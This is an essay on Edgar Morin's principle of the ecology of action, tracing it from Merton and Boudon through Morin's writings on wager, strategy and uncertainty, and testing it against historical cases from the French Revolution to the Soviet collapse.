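# Edgar Morin's ecology of action and the unintended consequences of technology

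## Unintended consequences and the first statement of the principle, 1936 to 1980

The ecology of action, a principle that the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin named in 1980, holds that an action's effects depend on the surroundings it enters as well as on the intention behind it. The results can therefore differ from what was intended, or even be the opposite. For example, a city that widens a road to reduce traffic jams may attract so many new drivers that the jams return. Morin drew the principle mainly from political history and later applied it to science and technology.

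Morin was born Edgar Nahoum in Paris on 8 July 1921 and died there on 29 May 2026, according to Tageblatt's *Hommage à Edgar Morin* (2026). "Morin" was a cover name from his years in the French Resistance, during which he also joined the Communist Party. The party expelled him in 1951, the same year he joined the CNRS, the French national research organisation, as a sociologist without a doctorate. His main work, *La Méthode*, came out in six volumes between 1977 and 2004, and the ecology of action appears in the second.

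### Merton and Boudon

Sociologists had studied unintended results for decades before Morin named his principle. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its first systematic treatment in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He defined purposive action as conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. He did not assume that unanticipated consequences are bad, and he identified five factors that prevent people from foreseeing them.

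The plainest cause of unintended consequences is ignorance. Engineers who dig irrigation canals may not know that the still water will spread schistosomiasis, a disease that freshwater snails carry. Merton also counted as ignorance the situations in which so many forces interact that nobody could calculate the result. The next cause is error, especially the habit of repeating what seemed to work before. In 1935 Australian sugar researchers imported cane toads, which had a reputation for eating beetles on plantations overseas. The toads failed to control the beetles and became a pest themselves.

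Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest," meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider later ones. Farmers who need this year's harvest, for example, may keep irrigating while salt builds up in the soil and lowers future yields. Basic values, the fourth source, can have a similar effect because they may require an act regardless of its consequences. Merton's own example came from Max Weber's work on Protestantism. Believers worked hard and spent little because their faith demanded it, but their savings made them rich, and wealth gradually weakened their austerity.

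The last source is the public prediction that defeats itself. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and that the mass of workers would grow poorer. Merton pointed out that socialists who spread this prediction encouraged workers to organise, and that organised labour then slowed the changes Marx expected.

Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist, described another route to an unwanted outcome in *Effets pervers et ordre social* (1977). A perverse effect is a result contrary to the one the actor sought, and in Boudon's account it can arise from the combination of many sensible choices, without anyone being ignorant or careless. Schooling was one of his main cases. Each family has a good reason to keep a child in education longer, since a higher diploma improves that child's chance of getting a good job. If most families do the same while the number of good jobs stays the same, each diploma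 leads to a lower position than before, and everyone has spent extra years studying. A family that foresaw this would still lose by holding back alone.

### Morin's route to the idea

Morin began his studies at the Sorbonne in 1939 and heard the lectures of Georges Lefebvre, a historian of the French Revolution. Meissonier (2023), in *Edgar Morin*, traces the ecology of action to those lectures, from which Morin learned how often decisions lead to the opposite of what was intended. Lefebvre also taught that historians read the past through the concerns of their own time. Morin concluded that observers have to observe themselves as well as their subject, and this became a lasting part of his method.

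Morin's own years as a Communist gave him an example of unintended consequences. He had joined the party believing that communism was the only road to universal brotherhood, and he explained Stalin's violence as a by-product of the general barbarism of the age. After the war, the Moscow trials and the Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe made that explanation hard to sustain. In a later lecture on complexity, Morin (2010) cited the Russian Revolution of 1917 as an example of the ecology of action. The revolutionaries wanted to end exploitation, but after seventy years and enormous bloodshed the revolution had led to a capitalism "even more fierce and savage" than the one under the tsars. He also cited Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to save the Soviet Union through reform but helped to break it up.

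Gorbachev is the better example because he came to power six years before the Soviet Union ended, and one can trace the links between his reforms and its collapse. So many other people made decisions between 1917 and 1991 that one can learn rather little about the first act from the outcome.

In 1969 Morin went to the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in California. There, according to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales's *Biography Edgar Morin*, he took up information theory, systems theory and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. These fields gave him the vocabulary for a general account of unintended consequences. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Feedback can dampen a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating once the room is warm. It can also amplify one, as when two rival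 states each buy weapons because the other has just done so.

Morin went further with the idea of the recursive loop, in which the products of a process help to produce the process itself. People make a society by living and talking together, and its language and customs shape them in turn. He used the word inter-retroactions for all the mutual influences and feedbacks in the surroundings that an action enters. The prefix "inter" matters because the people affected by an act respond to one another as well as to the person who acted.

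These notions belong to a larger programme, complex thought, which is the study of things together with their relations, contexts and contradictions, without reducing them to separate parts. "Complex" here has the sense of its Latin root *complexus*, "woven together", rather than "complicated", as da Silva (2021) notes in a report of a lecture on *La Méthode*. Solana Ruiz (2019), in *El pensamiento complejo de Edgar Morin en acción, algunos ejemplos*, lists among the programme's principles "auto-eco-explanation", the explanation of a thing by both its own organisation and its environment. The ecology of action treats human acts in the same way. The programme's name is probably newer than the principle. Le Moigne (2009), in *L’Intelligence de l’Action appelle l’exercice de la Pensée Complexe*, dates "ecology of action" to 1980 and believes that "complex thought" first appeared two years later.

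### The statement of 1980

Morin set out the principle in *La Vie de la vie* ("The Life of Life"), the second volume of *La Méthode*. In *Agir en écologue de l'action*, Nourrit (2024) quotes a sentence from it, "L'action est avant tout jeu écologisé" (action is above all a game that its environment has taken over), and finds two principles in the text. The first is that an action depends on both the actor's intentions and the conditions of the setting in which it takes place. The second is that an action's long-term effects are unpredictable, because chance and disorder act on it along the way.

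In their summary of the volume, Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales add that an action often escapes the control of the person who started it and has unexpected effects, sometimes the opposite of those expected, so it is most effective at the start. Morin also drew a moral conclusion, calling the ecology of action an invitation to leave behind "manicheist pseudo-ethics", which divides the world into good and evil sides. If an act's surroundings help determine what it becomes, being on the good side does not guarantee a good result.

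Morin referred here to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that every act falls into an existing web of human relationships, where it starts chains of reaction that the actor can neither foresee nor undo. Arendt had thus used the central image before Morin, who added the link with biology and cybernetics. He returned to the wording in *Éthique* (2004).

The word "ecology" can mislead here, since the same pages also discuss the damage that societies do to nature. Nourrit therefore distinguishes ecological action, meaning action to protect the environment, from the ecology of action, which concerns any act at all, including a tax reform or a declaration of war. Morin took the word from the science of ecosystems. Much of *La Vie de la vie* is about how living things are both autonomous and dependent. An organism follows its own law, repairs itself and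 reproduces, but to do so it has to draw energy, matter and information from an ecosystem that it does not control and that also shapes it. The more autonomous a being becomes, the more it depends on its complex surroundings.

The actor's intention gives an act its first direction, and then the surroundings shape it as an ecosystem shapes an organism. This resembles heredity, which Morin discusses in the same volume. Just as a plant's appearance depends on soil and light as well as genes, what a policy turns into depends on its surroundings as well as the intention behind it.

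The comparison is limited because an organism senses changes around it and adjusts, whereas only people can correct a law or a declaration. The surroundings also differ, because people interpret a political act and try to use it for their own ends, which soil and light cannot do.

### How an act escapes its author

The French Revolution, which Lefebvre taught, is a case where the process can be followed step by step. In 1788 the French crown was nearly bankrupt and wanted to tax the privileged orders more heavily. Many nobles, and the judges of the high courts known as parlements, wanted to protect their privileges and gain a share in government. They resisted the new taxes and demanded that the king summon the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. In August 1788 Louis XVI gave way. Up to this point the action had worked as they intended,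 which fits Morin's remark that an action is most effective at its start.

The parlement of Paris responded in September by ruling that the Estates should keep the form of 1614, in which each order voted separately and the two privileged orders could outvote the commoners. Writers who had cheered the judges as enemies of despotism turned against them. Commoners demanded twice as many deputies and a vote by head, and the king granted the extra deputies in December.

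In 1789, feedback began to drive events. The quarrel about voting led the commoners' deputies to declare themselves a National Assembly in June. The king moved troops towards Paris, fear of the troops helped to bring a crowd to the Bastille, and its fall encouraged revolt in the countryside. Lefebvre's *La Grande Peur de 1789* (1932) examines the rural panic of that summer. Villagers who heard rumours of brigands took up arms, and from a distance they looked like brigands to the next village, which armed in turn. Nobody directed this loop, and each round made the next more likely.

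The nobles had called for the Estates General to defend their position, but their demand became the first step in the revolution that destroyed it. On the night of 4 August 1789, the Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges.

A ruined treasury and the bad harvest of 1788 also weakened the old order, which might have fallen even without the nobles' demand. The principle gives no way to tell how much of an outcome is due to the act and how much to the circumstances it met. It can make sense of a reversal afterwards, but it would have been equally compatible with the nobles' success.

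### What Morin adds to Merton

Merton's analysis is mostly about what the actor knows, assumes, wants or believes before acting. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) describes his sources of unanticipated consequences as cognitive factors that limit correct anticipation. Morin's analysis begins once the act is under way and others respond to it. Someone with excellent information, no haste and no dogma would avoid most of the problems Merton lists. On Morin's account, this person's act could still have unintended consequences, because the responses that will decide the outcome do not yet exist at the moment of decision. The nobles of 1788 could have studied every grievance in the kingdom and still not learned what choices commoners, king and peasants would make in response to one another a year later.

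The two accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. Merton's self-defeating prediction is a feedback loop, though he does not call it one. His discussion of ignorance allows for complexity, and he observed that no action takes place in a social vacuum, so its effects spread into areas the actor never considered. A follower of Merton could say that Morin has only renamed ignorance, since anyone who knew how everybody would respond could foresee the result.

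The success of that reply depends on whether more study could remove the ignorance. Sometimes it could, as people could have discovered the link between still water and schistosomiasis before they dug the canals. But when people form their responses only after the act, and partly in reply to each other, prior research can narrow the range of outcomes without identifying which one will occur. Morin's principle is strongest in such cases, which include revolutions and reforms, and adds little where the surroundings are stable. In 1980 he offered no way to measure how far ahead a given action remains predictable.

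Morin added a claim that is not in Merton's list, that a person's control over an action is greatest at the beginning and weakens as others respond. The actor therefore has to keep watching and correcting after the decision, as well as trying to foresee the effects beforehand. Morin later developed this idea under the names of wager and strategy. Merton's list remains more useful for working out why a particular plan went wrong, because it separates causes that call for different remedies. For example, research can reduce ignorance, but it will do little to change the decisions of people who already know about the later harm and want the harvest anyway.

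## Action as a wager: Introduction à la pensée complexe, 1987 to 1990

In 1987 Morin published an article on complexity and decision-making in the periodical *Management France*. He revised it as a chapter on action in *Introduction à la pensée complexe* (Morin, 1990). He had explained in 1980 why actions escape the control of the people who take them, and in the chapter he adds what those people can do about it.

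Morin argues that every decision is a wager, made in the knowledge that its outcome is uncertain and may be bad. Action can seem to make things simpler, which Morin illustrates with Alexander the Great, who according to legend took his sword to the Gordian knot that nobody could untie. A manager who ends a long discussion by choosing one of two plans may feel a similar relief, but the outcome is still uncertain. Morin took the idea of the wager from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher who treated belief in God as a bet, and extended it to philosophical and political convictions. Morin's own wartime communism had been a wager of this kind.

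### Strategy, programmes and chance

If action is a wager, the actor needs what Morin calls a strategy. Strategists make a first decision, imagine several ways events might go, and change the plan as they get new information or accidents happen. A programme is a sequence of steps fixed in advance, and it suits stable surroundings. People who drive to work follow a programme for much of the way, but they need a strategy when they meet an unexpected traffic jam and must decide whether to take another route.

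Morin recommends using many small programmes, which save thought and leave attention free for the decisions that need it. The difficulty is knowing when to abandon one. Drivers can see a traffic jam, but a firm slowly losing customers to a new competitor may keep to its routine for years, because people who follow a routine have stopped looking for reasons to leave it.

In the book's next chapter, Morin uses the Soviet economy to show what happens when an organisation relies on a programme alone. Central planners fixed production in such detail that nobody could follow the plan as written. Factory directors telephoned one another to swap products, and workers skipped work to earn money at odd jobs. Morin concludes that this improvisation kept the planned economy running. He also accepts that an administration in which everyone acted as a strategist would fall into disorder.

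A strategist tries to reduce chance, as an army does when it sends out scouts and spies, but can also use it. Footballers use chance when they build an attack from a ball the other team has given away. Morin's military example is Napoleon's victory over the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in 1805, where fog hid French troop movements. Morin writes that Napoleon built his strategy around the fog, which overstates its role. Napoleon had already weakened his right wing to draw the enemy down from the high ground in the centre, and he could use the fog because it fitted this plan, helping to conceal the troops who attacked there.

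### Luther and drift

Small differences at the start can also lead to very different results. Morin describes bifurcations, the points where paths divide, and drift, an action's gradual movement away from its first aim under the pressure of events. His example is Martin Luther, who at first believed he agreed with the Church and only wanted to end papal abuses in Germany. When he had to choose between giving up and going on, he went on and turned from a reformer into a rebel.

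Morin places the Wittenberg theses of 1517 at the end of this process, as a declaration of war, but they belong at its beginning. Luther wrote them to invite a debate about indulgences, which the Church sold as a remission of punishment for sins. Printers spread them through Germany, and Rome demanded that he retract. In a public debate in 1519, his opponent pressed him until he denied that Church councils were always right. In 1520 Pope Leo X issued a document threatening to excommunicate him. Luther burned it, and the pope excommunicated him in January 1521. With the dates corrected, the story is a better example of drift, because at each step Luther was responding to other people's reactions to him.

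It is weaker evidence of bifurcation, since we cannot tell from one life how a similar beginning might have led elsewhere. A comparison with Erasmus would help because he attacked many of the same abuses but stayed in the Church until his death. However, he also differed from Luther in theology and temperament.

Morin's word for drift is *dérive*, which also describes a boat drifting off course in a current. Robin Postel's English translation, *On Complexity* (2008), uses "derailments", which suggests a sudden accident that everyone notices. Drift is harder to detect, because a person can adjust to each small step without seeing how far the aim has moved.

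### Following, correcting and destroying an action

Morin then introduces the ecology of action and compares an act that escapes its author's control to a boomerang. He concludes that people have to follow an action after they begin it, correct it if there is still time, and sometimes destroy it.

Following an action means continuing to measure after the decision, and checking whether the aim was met as well as how much work was done. A city that widens a road to reduce delays should record journey times there and on neighbouring streets for several years. If it only counts the kilometres of new lane, the project will look successful even when the jams have returned. It also helps to write down the expected result beforehand, because people easily come to believe that they had wanted whatever happened.

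Correcting an action takes authority and money, and it becomes harder as other people build on the decision. The city could introduce a toll soon after the road opens. Ten years later, thousands of households may have bought homes expecting the road to stay free, and they will oppose the toll. Evidence of a problem also takes time to collect, so the actor may have to choose between correcting early on weak evidence and waiting until correction is much harder. Any correction is also an action, so it has side effects too.

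Morin illustrates the duty to destroy with NASA, which he says sends a second rocket to blow up one that leaves its course. In practice the rocket carries its own explosives, which a safety officer on the ground sets off by radio. In July 1962 an officer destroyed Mariner 1, a probe bound for Venus, about five minutes after launch because it had veered off course. A few seconds later the upper stage would have separated, and the command would no longer have worked. The real procedure is more instructive than Morin's version because engineers install the explosives and define the permitted flight path before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to save the mission.

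Governments often make no such preparation. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde, under a treaty that made withdrawal very difficult. Britain had asked for this protection because it feared that France might pull out. Two years later a new British government wanted to cancel the project because of its cost, but found that the treaty bound Britain too. Only the two national airlines bought the aircraft.

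In a 2019 interview with Meissonier, Morin said that he asks of a development such as globalisation whether it is the right path, whether it is dangerous and whether people can change it. Before signing the treaty, the British government would have done well to ask whether it could change course later. With some acts, such as a declaration of war, withdrawing the decision cannot stop the consequences. The duty to destroy comes too late for these acts, and the only protection is more caution beforehand.

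### The all-oil policy

Morin's main example of a plan that failed because it was too simple is *le tout-pétrole*, the policy of relying on oil for most energy needs. His account is brief and gives no dates. In the 1950s and 1960s, Western European governments let cheap imported oil replace coal. France planned from 1960 to reduce its coal production, and by 1973 oil provided about two-thirds of the country's energy. According to Morin, the experts considered only the price and left out the exhaustion of reserves, the producing countries' desire for independence, and the political disadvantages.

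Producers' desire for independence soon affected supply. After oil companies cut the official price used to calculate their payments to producing countries, several of those countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. Algeria, which had won independence from France in 1962, took majority control of French oil companies' operations there in 1971. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers reduced their output, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled. In 1979, a revolution that brought religious leaders to power in Iran led to another steep rise. The depletion of oil fields played a smaller part. American production had peaked in 1970, so the United States could no longer make up for lost supplies as it had in earlier crises.

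Morin writes that the experts had ignored history, geography, sociology, politics, religion and mythology, and that these "took their revenge". A feedback loop explains the reversal better than this metaphor. The low price encouraged importing countries to depend on oil, and their dependence gave producers the power to raise the price, so the policy helped to end the low price that had justified it.

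However, Morin judges the policy by how it ended. Cheap oil also supported many years of rapid growth, and a fair verdict would weigh that gain against the later losses. He also expects a great deal of the experts he criticizes, since no planner can study six further subjects before every decision. *Restricted and general complexity* (2026), an i2Insights blog post, notes that trying to know everything first would take all our time, and that the situation would meanwhile change. It advises accepting some simplification and staying alert to the assumptions behind it.

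By that standard the planners had good reason to start with the price, but they were wrong to forget that it depended on the consent of the producing countries. They had warnings when Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, a main route for oil tankers, in 1956. If they had asked what would happen when that consent ended, they could have kept more coal mines open or stored more oil, at a cost they could estimate.

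### Trivial and non-trivial machines

To explain why such reversals are hard to predict, Morin borrows a distinction from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and cyberneticist. In a trivial machine, each input always produces the same output, so anyone who knows the inputs can predict the behaviour. Von Foerster's diagrams, reproduced in Fischer (2014), pair this machine with a simple table of inputs and outputs. A non-trivial machine's outputs cannot be predicted from its inputs alone, because they also depend on an internal state that each input can change. An employee who agrees to work late on Monday may refuse the same request on Friday because of what happened on Monday.

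In symbols, a trivial machine computes its output *y* from its input *x*, so that *y = f(x)*. A non-trivial machine has an internal state *z* as well, and follows two rules:

- output: *y = F(x, z)*
- next state: *z′ = G(x, z)*

The second rule makes it very hard to work out the machine's design by watching it. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are 4⁴, or 256, possible trivial machines. If the machine also has four internal states, each of the 16 combinations of input and state can lead to any of 16 combinations of output and next state. That allows 16¹⁶ sets of rules, about 18 billion billion.

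Morin applies the idea to individuals, companies and societies. Most of the time, he says, people behave like trivial machines, because social life requires them to be predictable. In a crisis they become non-trivial. His examples include Joan of Arc, who heard voices and set out to find the king of France, and the Chinese students who filled the streets in 1989. For von Foerster, a machine's design makes it trivial or non-trivial, and it does not change from one to the other. The two accounts are compatible if people always have an internal state that changes so little in calm times that observers can ignore it.

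The two men also disagreed about the source of unpredictability. At a symposium that Morin also attended, von Foerster (1984) argued in *Disorder/Order* that chance reflects the observer's inability to make infallible inductions and is not a property of nature. A non-trivial machine can follow fixed rules and still surprise anyone who cannot see inside it. Morin makes the stronger claim that nobody can predict the emergence of anything new. The difference matters in practice because, if a surprise comes from a hidden state, a government can reduce it by learning what citizens privately think, for example by allowing a free press.

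Morin defines a crisis as an increase in uncertainty. Conflicts that people had kept under control come into the open, and the feedback loops that normally dampen disturbances weaken or break, so a small event can grow into a large one. The opening of the Berlin Wall illustrates this. On 9 November 1989 an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told journalists that new rules for travel to the West applied immediately. In an ordinary year the government would have corrected him the next morning. Instead, crowds gathered at the crossings that night, and the guards, who had no clear orders, opened the gates.

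Morin goes too far when he adds that everything important in world history was totally unexpected. In a 1970 essay, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union, although he expected it in the 1980s, through a war with China. Demographers foresaw the ageing of Europe's population decades ahead. Surprising events are also easier to remember as turning points, which makes history look less predictable than it was.

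### What the wager offers a decision-maker

Pascal's wager leads to a definite recommendation because Pascal states what each outcome is worth. Suppose that God exists with probability *p* and that a religious life requires a finite sacrifice *c*. The expected value of belief is then *p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Philosophers dispute the premises, but anyone who accepts them knows to choose belief. Morin gives neither probabilities nor values for the outcomes, so his wager cannot show whether a government should build a dam.

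Morin's use of "wager" keeps Pascal's point that one cannot avoid betting. A government that puts off building a dam is betting that it will not need the water or the electricity. Decision-makers who treat an action as a wager also have to say what they stand to lose and what would count as losing, which people who feel certain rarely do.

Morin's wager is more useful for policy than Pascal's because most actors receive information along the way and can change the bet, whereas Pascal's believer learns the result only after death. For example, a project with equal chances of gaining 30 million euros and losing 40 million has an expected loss of 5 million. If managers can recognise failure early and stop when they have lost only 10 million, the project has an expected gain of 10 million. The duties to follow an action and to destroy it can therefore turn a bad bet into a good one, provided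 that the warning is reliable and someone has the power to stop. Morin did not make this calculation or give the figures it requires.

Morin wrote that complex thought helps with the strategy that can solve problems but does not solve them by itself. He adapted a French proverb: "Help yourself, and complex thought will help you." He compared complex thought to a written reminder that reality changes and something new is going to appear. Such a reminder can lead an organisation to set a review date or keep money in reserve, but it cannot help anyone choose between plans because it applies equally to all of them.

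## Rules for acting under uncertainty and the objections to them, 1999 to 2005

In October 1999 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published Morin's *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur*, a short book on what schools everywhere should teach. One of its seven subjects is how to face uncertainty. Morin repeats his earlier advice about wager and strategy there and adds some principles about how actions go wrong. An English edition, *Seven complex lessons in education for the future*, followed in 2001.

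Morin announces four principles but numbers only three. He calls these three loops because each joins two things that act on each other. The fourth is presumably the unpredictability of long-term effects, which he discusses next.

### Risk and precaution

Anyone who acts under uncertainty has to take both risks and precautions, and the two needs conflict. A health ministry that waits for complete evidence about a new vaccine leaves people exposed to the disease, but if it approves the vaccine at once, it may expose them to unknown side effects. Morin thinks the actor must respect both needs. He quotes the Athenian statesman Pericles, who boasted that his fellow citizens combined daring with careful thought, while other peoples were bold out of ignorance and hesitated when they reflected.

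Pericles gave that speech early in a war with Sparta, and his plan for the war mixed boldness and caution. He was willing to fight the strongest army in Greece but refused to meet it on land, so he brought the rural population inside the city walls and relied on the fleet. In 430 BC a plague broke out, and the crowding made it worse. Pericles died the following year. Bringing people inside the walls was a precaution, but like any action, it had unintended effects.

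Morin gives no rule for how much precaution to take. In his 2005 lecture *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, he remarks only that precaution sometimes takes a good deal of invention. One common method is to try a measure on a small scale first, which limits the loss and produces information. This works less well when the effects depend on scale. A training course that helps a hundred people find jobs may do much less for a hundred thousand, because they will compete for the same vacancies.

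### Ends and means

The means chosen to serve an end can change that end. Morin's example is the Cheka, the political police that the Bolsheviks set up in December 1917 to defend their revolution. In his account, it first corrupted the socialist project and then became an end in itself, a police power that perpetuated itself under the successive names of GPU, NKVD and KGB. This can happen because a political police force has staff, informers and a budget, and it keeps them by finding enemies. The government also relies on the police for information about threats, so it depends on the force's own evidence when deciding whether the force is still necessary.

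Morin says that trickery, lies and force can save a just cause without contaminating it if they are exceptional and temporary. His own life provides an example. According to Meissonier, Morin used false papers to avoid forced labour in Germany, and his work for the Resistance included forging papers. The forgery ended with the occupation, though he kept the name "Morin".

The condition is hard to apply in advance, however. The founders of the Cheka, whose name is short for the Russian for "Extraordinary Commission", also presented it as a response to an emergency. The forgers had no reason to continue after the liberation, whereas the Cheka's officers had careers to protect. A government that wants an emergency measure to stay temporary can give it an expiry date and let people who gain nothing from the measure decide whether to renew it.

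Morin adds that wicked acts can have good results because of the reactions they provoke. In 1963 the police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on black demonstrators, and the photographs helped build support for the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### Action and context

The third loop is the ecology of action, in which an action's surroundings can turn it against the person who took it. Morin's best example, which is new, is the Spanish dictator General Francisco Franco, who named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 so that the regime would survive him. Franco died in November 1975. The following July the new king appointed Adolfo Suárez, who came from the regime's ranks, as head of government, and in November Suárez persuaded Franco's parliament to pass a law that led to free elections in 1977. Strikes and an organised opposition pressed for change from outside. Many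 officers and officials accepted the reform because it came from the man Franco had chosen, so Franco's choice of successor helped to bring about the change he had wanted to prevent.

Most Spaniards welcomed this reversal, so an action that escapes its author need not end badly. A simpler explanation is that Franco misjudged a prince who kept his opinions to himself, which Merton would have called ignorance. But the surroundings mattered too, since a king with the same opinions could have done far less in the 1940s, when the regime had recently crushed its opponents.

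### Why long-term effects are hard to predict

Morin accepts that people can estimate the short-term effects of an action, but he says the long-term effects are unpredictable. His example is 1789, whose consequences were "all unexpected": the Terror, the fall of Robespierre, Napoleon's empire, the return of the Bourbon kings and, much later, October 1917. This is an exaggeration. In 1790, nine years before Napoleon seized power, the British politician Edmund Burke predicted that a popular general would win the army's loyalty and become master of France, though he could not have known which general or when.

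Such limits exist partly because small differences can grow. In the 2005 lecture Morin notes that the solar system seems to move in perfect order, but physicists now regard it as chaotic over millions of years. Its laws may be exact, but nobody can know its initial state completely.

A short calculation, which is not Morin's, shows how quickly this can happen. It starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats this with each result. If *x* starts at 0.200, the first step gives 4 × 0.200 × 0.800 = 0.640. The table compares this series with one that starts at 0.201.

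| Step | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

For the first few steps, either series is a good forecast of the other. After nine steps the values are about 0.96 and 0.45, although the rule involves no chance. The difference doubles at each step on average, and nine doublings multiply it by 512. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely would therefore extend the useful forecast by only about three steps.

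Societies need not follow a rule like this. Morin himself distinguished restricted complexity, which i2Insights places in the world of models and mathematics, from the general complexity of the real world. The rule in the calculation never changes, but people pass new laws and invent new machines. Differences in a society can also shrink. If bread costs a little more in one town than in the next, traders will bring in the cheaper bread until the prices are nearly equal.

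Even in the calculation, some long-range predictions succeed. For almost every starting value, *x* is above 0.75 in a third of the steps in the long run, although someone who knows the starting value only roughly cannot tell whether the hundredth value will be above 0.75. Insurers can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Morin's claim is more convincing for particular chains of events, such as the one that began in 1789, than for averages and trends.

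Morin also cites mathematical theorems as limits on action, but one of them, Arrow's theorem, does not support his conclusion. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn everyone's rankings into one collective ranking and also meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Morin takes this to mean that nobody can derive a collective interest from individual interests. But the theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, and a method that also compares how much people stand to gain or lose can avoid this result. The theorem is also about choosing an aim, so it would be a problem even for someone who could foresee every effect.

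### Moral choice as a wager

*Éthique*, the last volume of *La Méthode*, came out in 2004 and extends these ideas to morality. *Reseña de "El Método 6. Ética" de Edgar Morin* (Loreto Benítez, 2009) reviews the Spanish edition and summarizes its argument. Morin had already denied in 1980 that being on the good side guarantees a good result, and he now concludes that a morality that ignores effects is inadequate. To show that selfish acts can also benefit a community, he cites Adam Smith's invisible hand and Bernard Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees*, a satire in which a hive prospers through the vices of its members. He also uses Goethe's *Faust*, in which Faust wants Margaret to be happy but ruins her, and the devil tries to ruin her but sets off the events that lead to her salvation.

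Moral philosophers often distinguish theories that judge an act by whether it follows a rule from those that judge it by its end. Morin thinks neither is enough. People who never lie may have to tell a murderer where a friend is hiding, and people who consider only the end may adopt means that corrupt it. Moral choice is therefore also a wager and needs a strategy. A person can have faith in a value, as Pascal had in God, and still doubt that it will win.

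In 1919 Max Weber argued that politicians must answer for the foreseeable results of what they do, but on Morin's account many important results are not foreseeable. Loreto Benítez reports Morin's view that a moral intention takes on its meaning only in the result of the act. Taken literally, this view makes morality depend on luck. If two doctors give the same well-chosen drug to similar patients, and one patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have detected, both doctors acted equally well. Morin's idea of the wager suggests that it is fairer to judge people's decisions by what they could have known at the time, and their later conduct by whether they looked for harm and responded to it. By that standard, a doctor who ignored the first signs of an allergic reaction would deserve blame.

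### The Soviet cases

In his 2005 lecture at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy, Morin said that the ecology of action has "a universal value", citing the revolution of 1917 and Gorbachev's reform as evidence. He noted that both religion and capitalism had returned to Russia, so everything the revolutionaries had wanted to destroy came back. Another explanation, based on the loop of ends and means, is that the revolution may have failed to bring freedom because its leaders pursued it through dictatorship, and that the surroundings may have had little effect.

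The order of events in the first months supports this. The Bolsheviks founded the Cheka about six weeks after taking power. In January 1918 they closed the Constituent Assembly, having won only about a quarter of the votes in the election for it, and full-scale civil war began later that year. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist who had welcomed the revolution, wrote in 1918 that without free elections and a free press, public life would die out and a few party leaders would rule. So within a year of the Bolsheviks taking power, it was possible to foresee a dictatorship over the workers from the means they were using.

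The surroundings explain more of what followed. War and economic collapse gave the leaders reasons, or excuses, for more repression, and the German revolution they were counting on did not bring a workers' government to power. Repression also created new opponents. In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, long a Bolshevik stronghold, rebelled and demanded free elections to the soviets, and the Red Army crushed them. Morin says in the lecture that one has to link internal causes, such as the limitations of Lenin's doctrine, with external ones, such as the hostility of the capitalist powers. That is sensible, but it makes 1917 a mixed case. Finland left the Russian Empire in the same year and fought a civil war in 1918, yet it held free elections in 1919. But it was much smaller and already had a working parliament, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the Bolsheviks' choices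 mattered.

Gorbachev's reform is a clearer case of an action reversed by its surroundings, because freer speech and contested elections are not ignoble means. Freer speech allowed national movements in the Baltic republics to publicise the secret 1939 agreement in which Hitler and Stalin divided Eastern Europe. Elections gave the republics leaders with mandates of their own, including Boris Yeltsin in Russia. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power and stop a treaty that would have loosened the union. Their failure discredited the central government, and the Soviet Union ended in December. The economy was also failing, which weakened the union whatever Gorbachev did.

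Morin's French examples are weaker. President Jacques Chirac called early elections in 1997 to secure a majority, but the Socialists won. In May 2005, four weeks before the lecture, he lost a referendum on a European constitution. We don't need inter-retroactions to explain these defeats, since anyone who calls a vote may lose it.

### A principle that fits every outcome

If Chirac's defeats count as evidence for the ecology of action, it is hard to see what would count against it. The principle would have fit a victory by Chirac equally well, just as it would have fit the success of the French nobles in 1788.

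One reply is that Morin never offered a forecast. In the CNRS Le Journal interview *Edgar Morin ou l’éloge de la pensée complexe*, he denied being a sceptic and said he had not written six volumes and 2,500 pages to arrive at scepticism. He held that knowing about hazards is also knowledge. That is true, but it does not show which actions need the most care.

A better reply is that some of Morin's claims could turn out to be false, so they are not empty. If control over an action weakens with time, forecasts of its more distant effects should be less accurate. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic forecasts over about twenty years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events around five years ahead, although Morin never said how fast control weakens. If coercive means tend to become ends, emergency powers should often outlast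 the emergency, and historians could count how often they do.

### Paralysis

In 1999, Morin rejected the idea that doing nothing is the safest response when any act can turn against its author. He wrote that the ecology of action is an invitation to wager, and doing nothing is a wager too. Nourrit, who applies Morin's ideas to the environmental crisis, writes that it is impossible to stand idle in the face of coming catastrophes.

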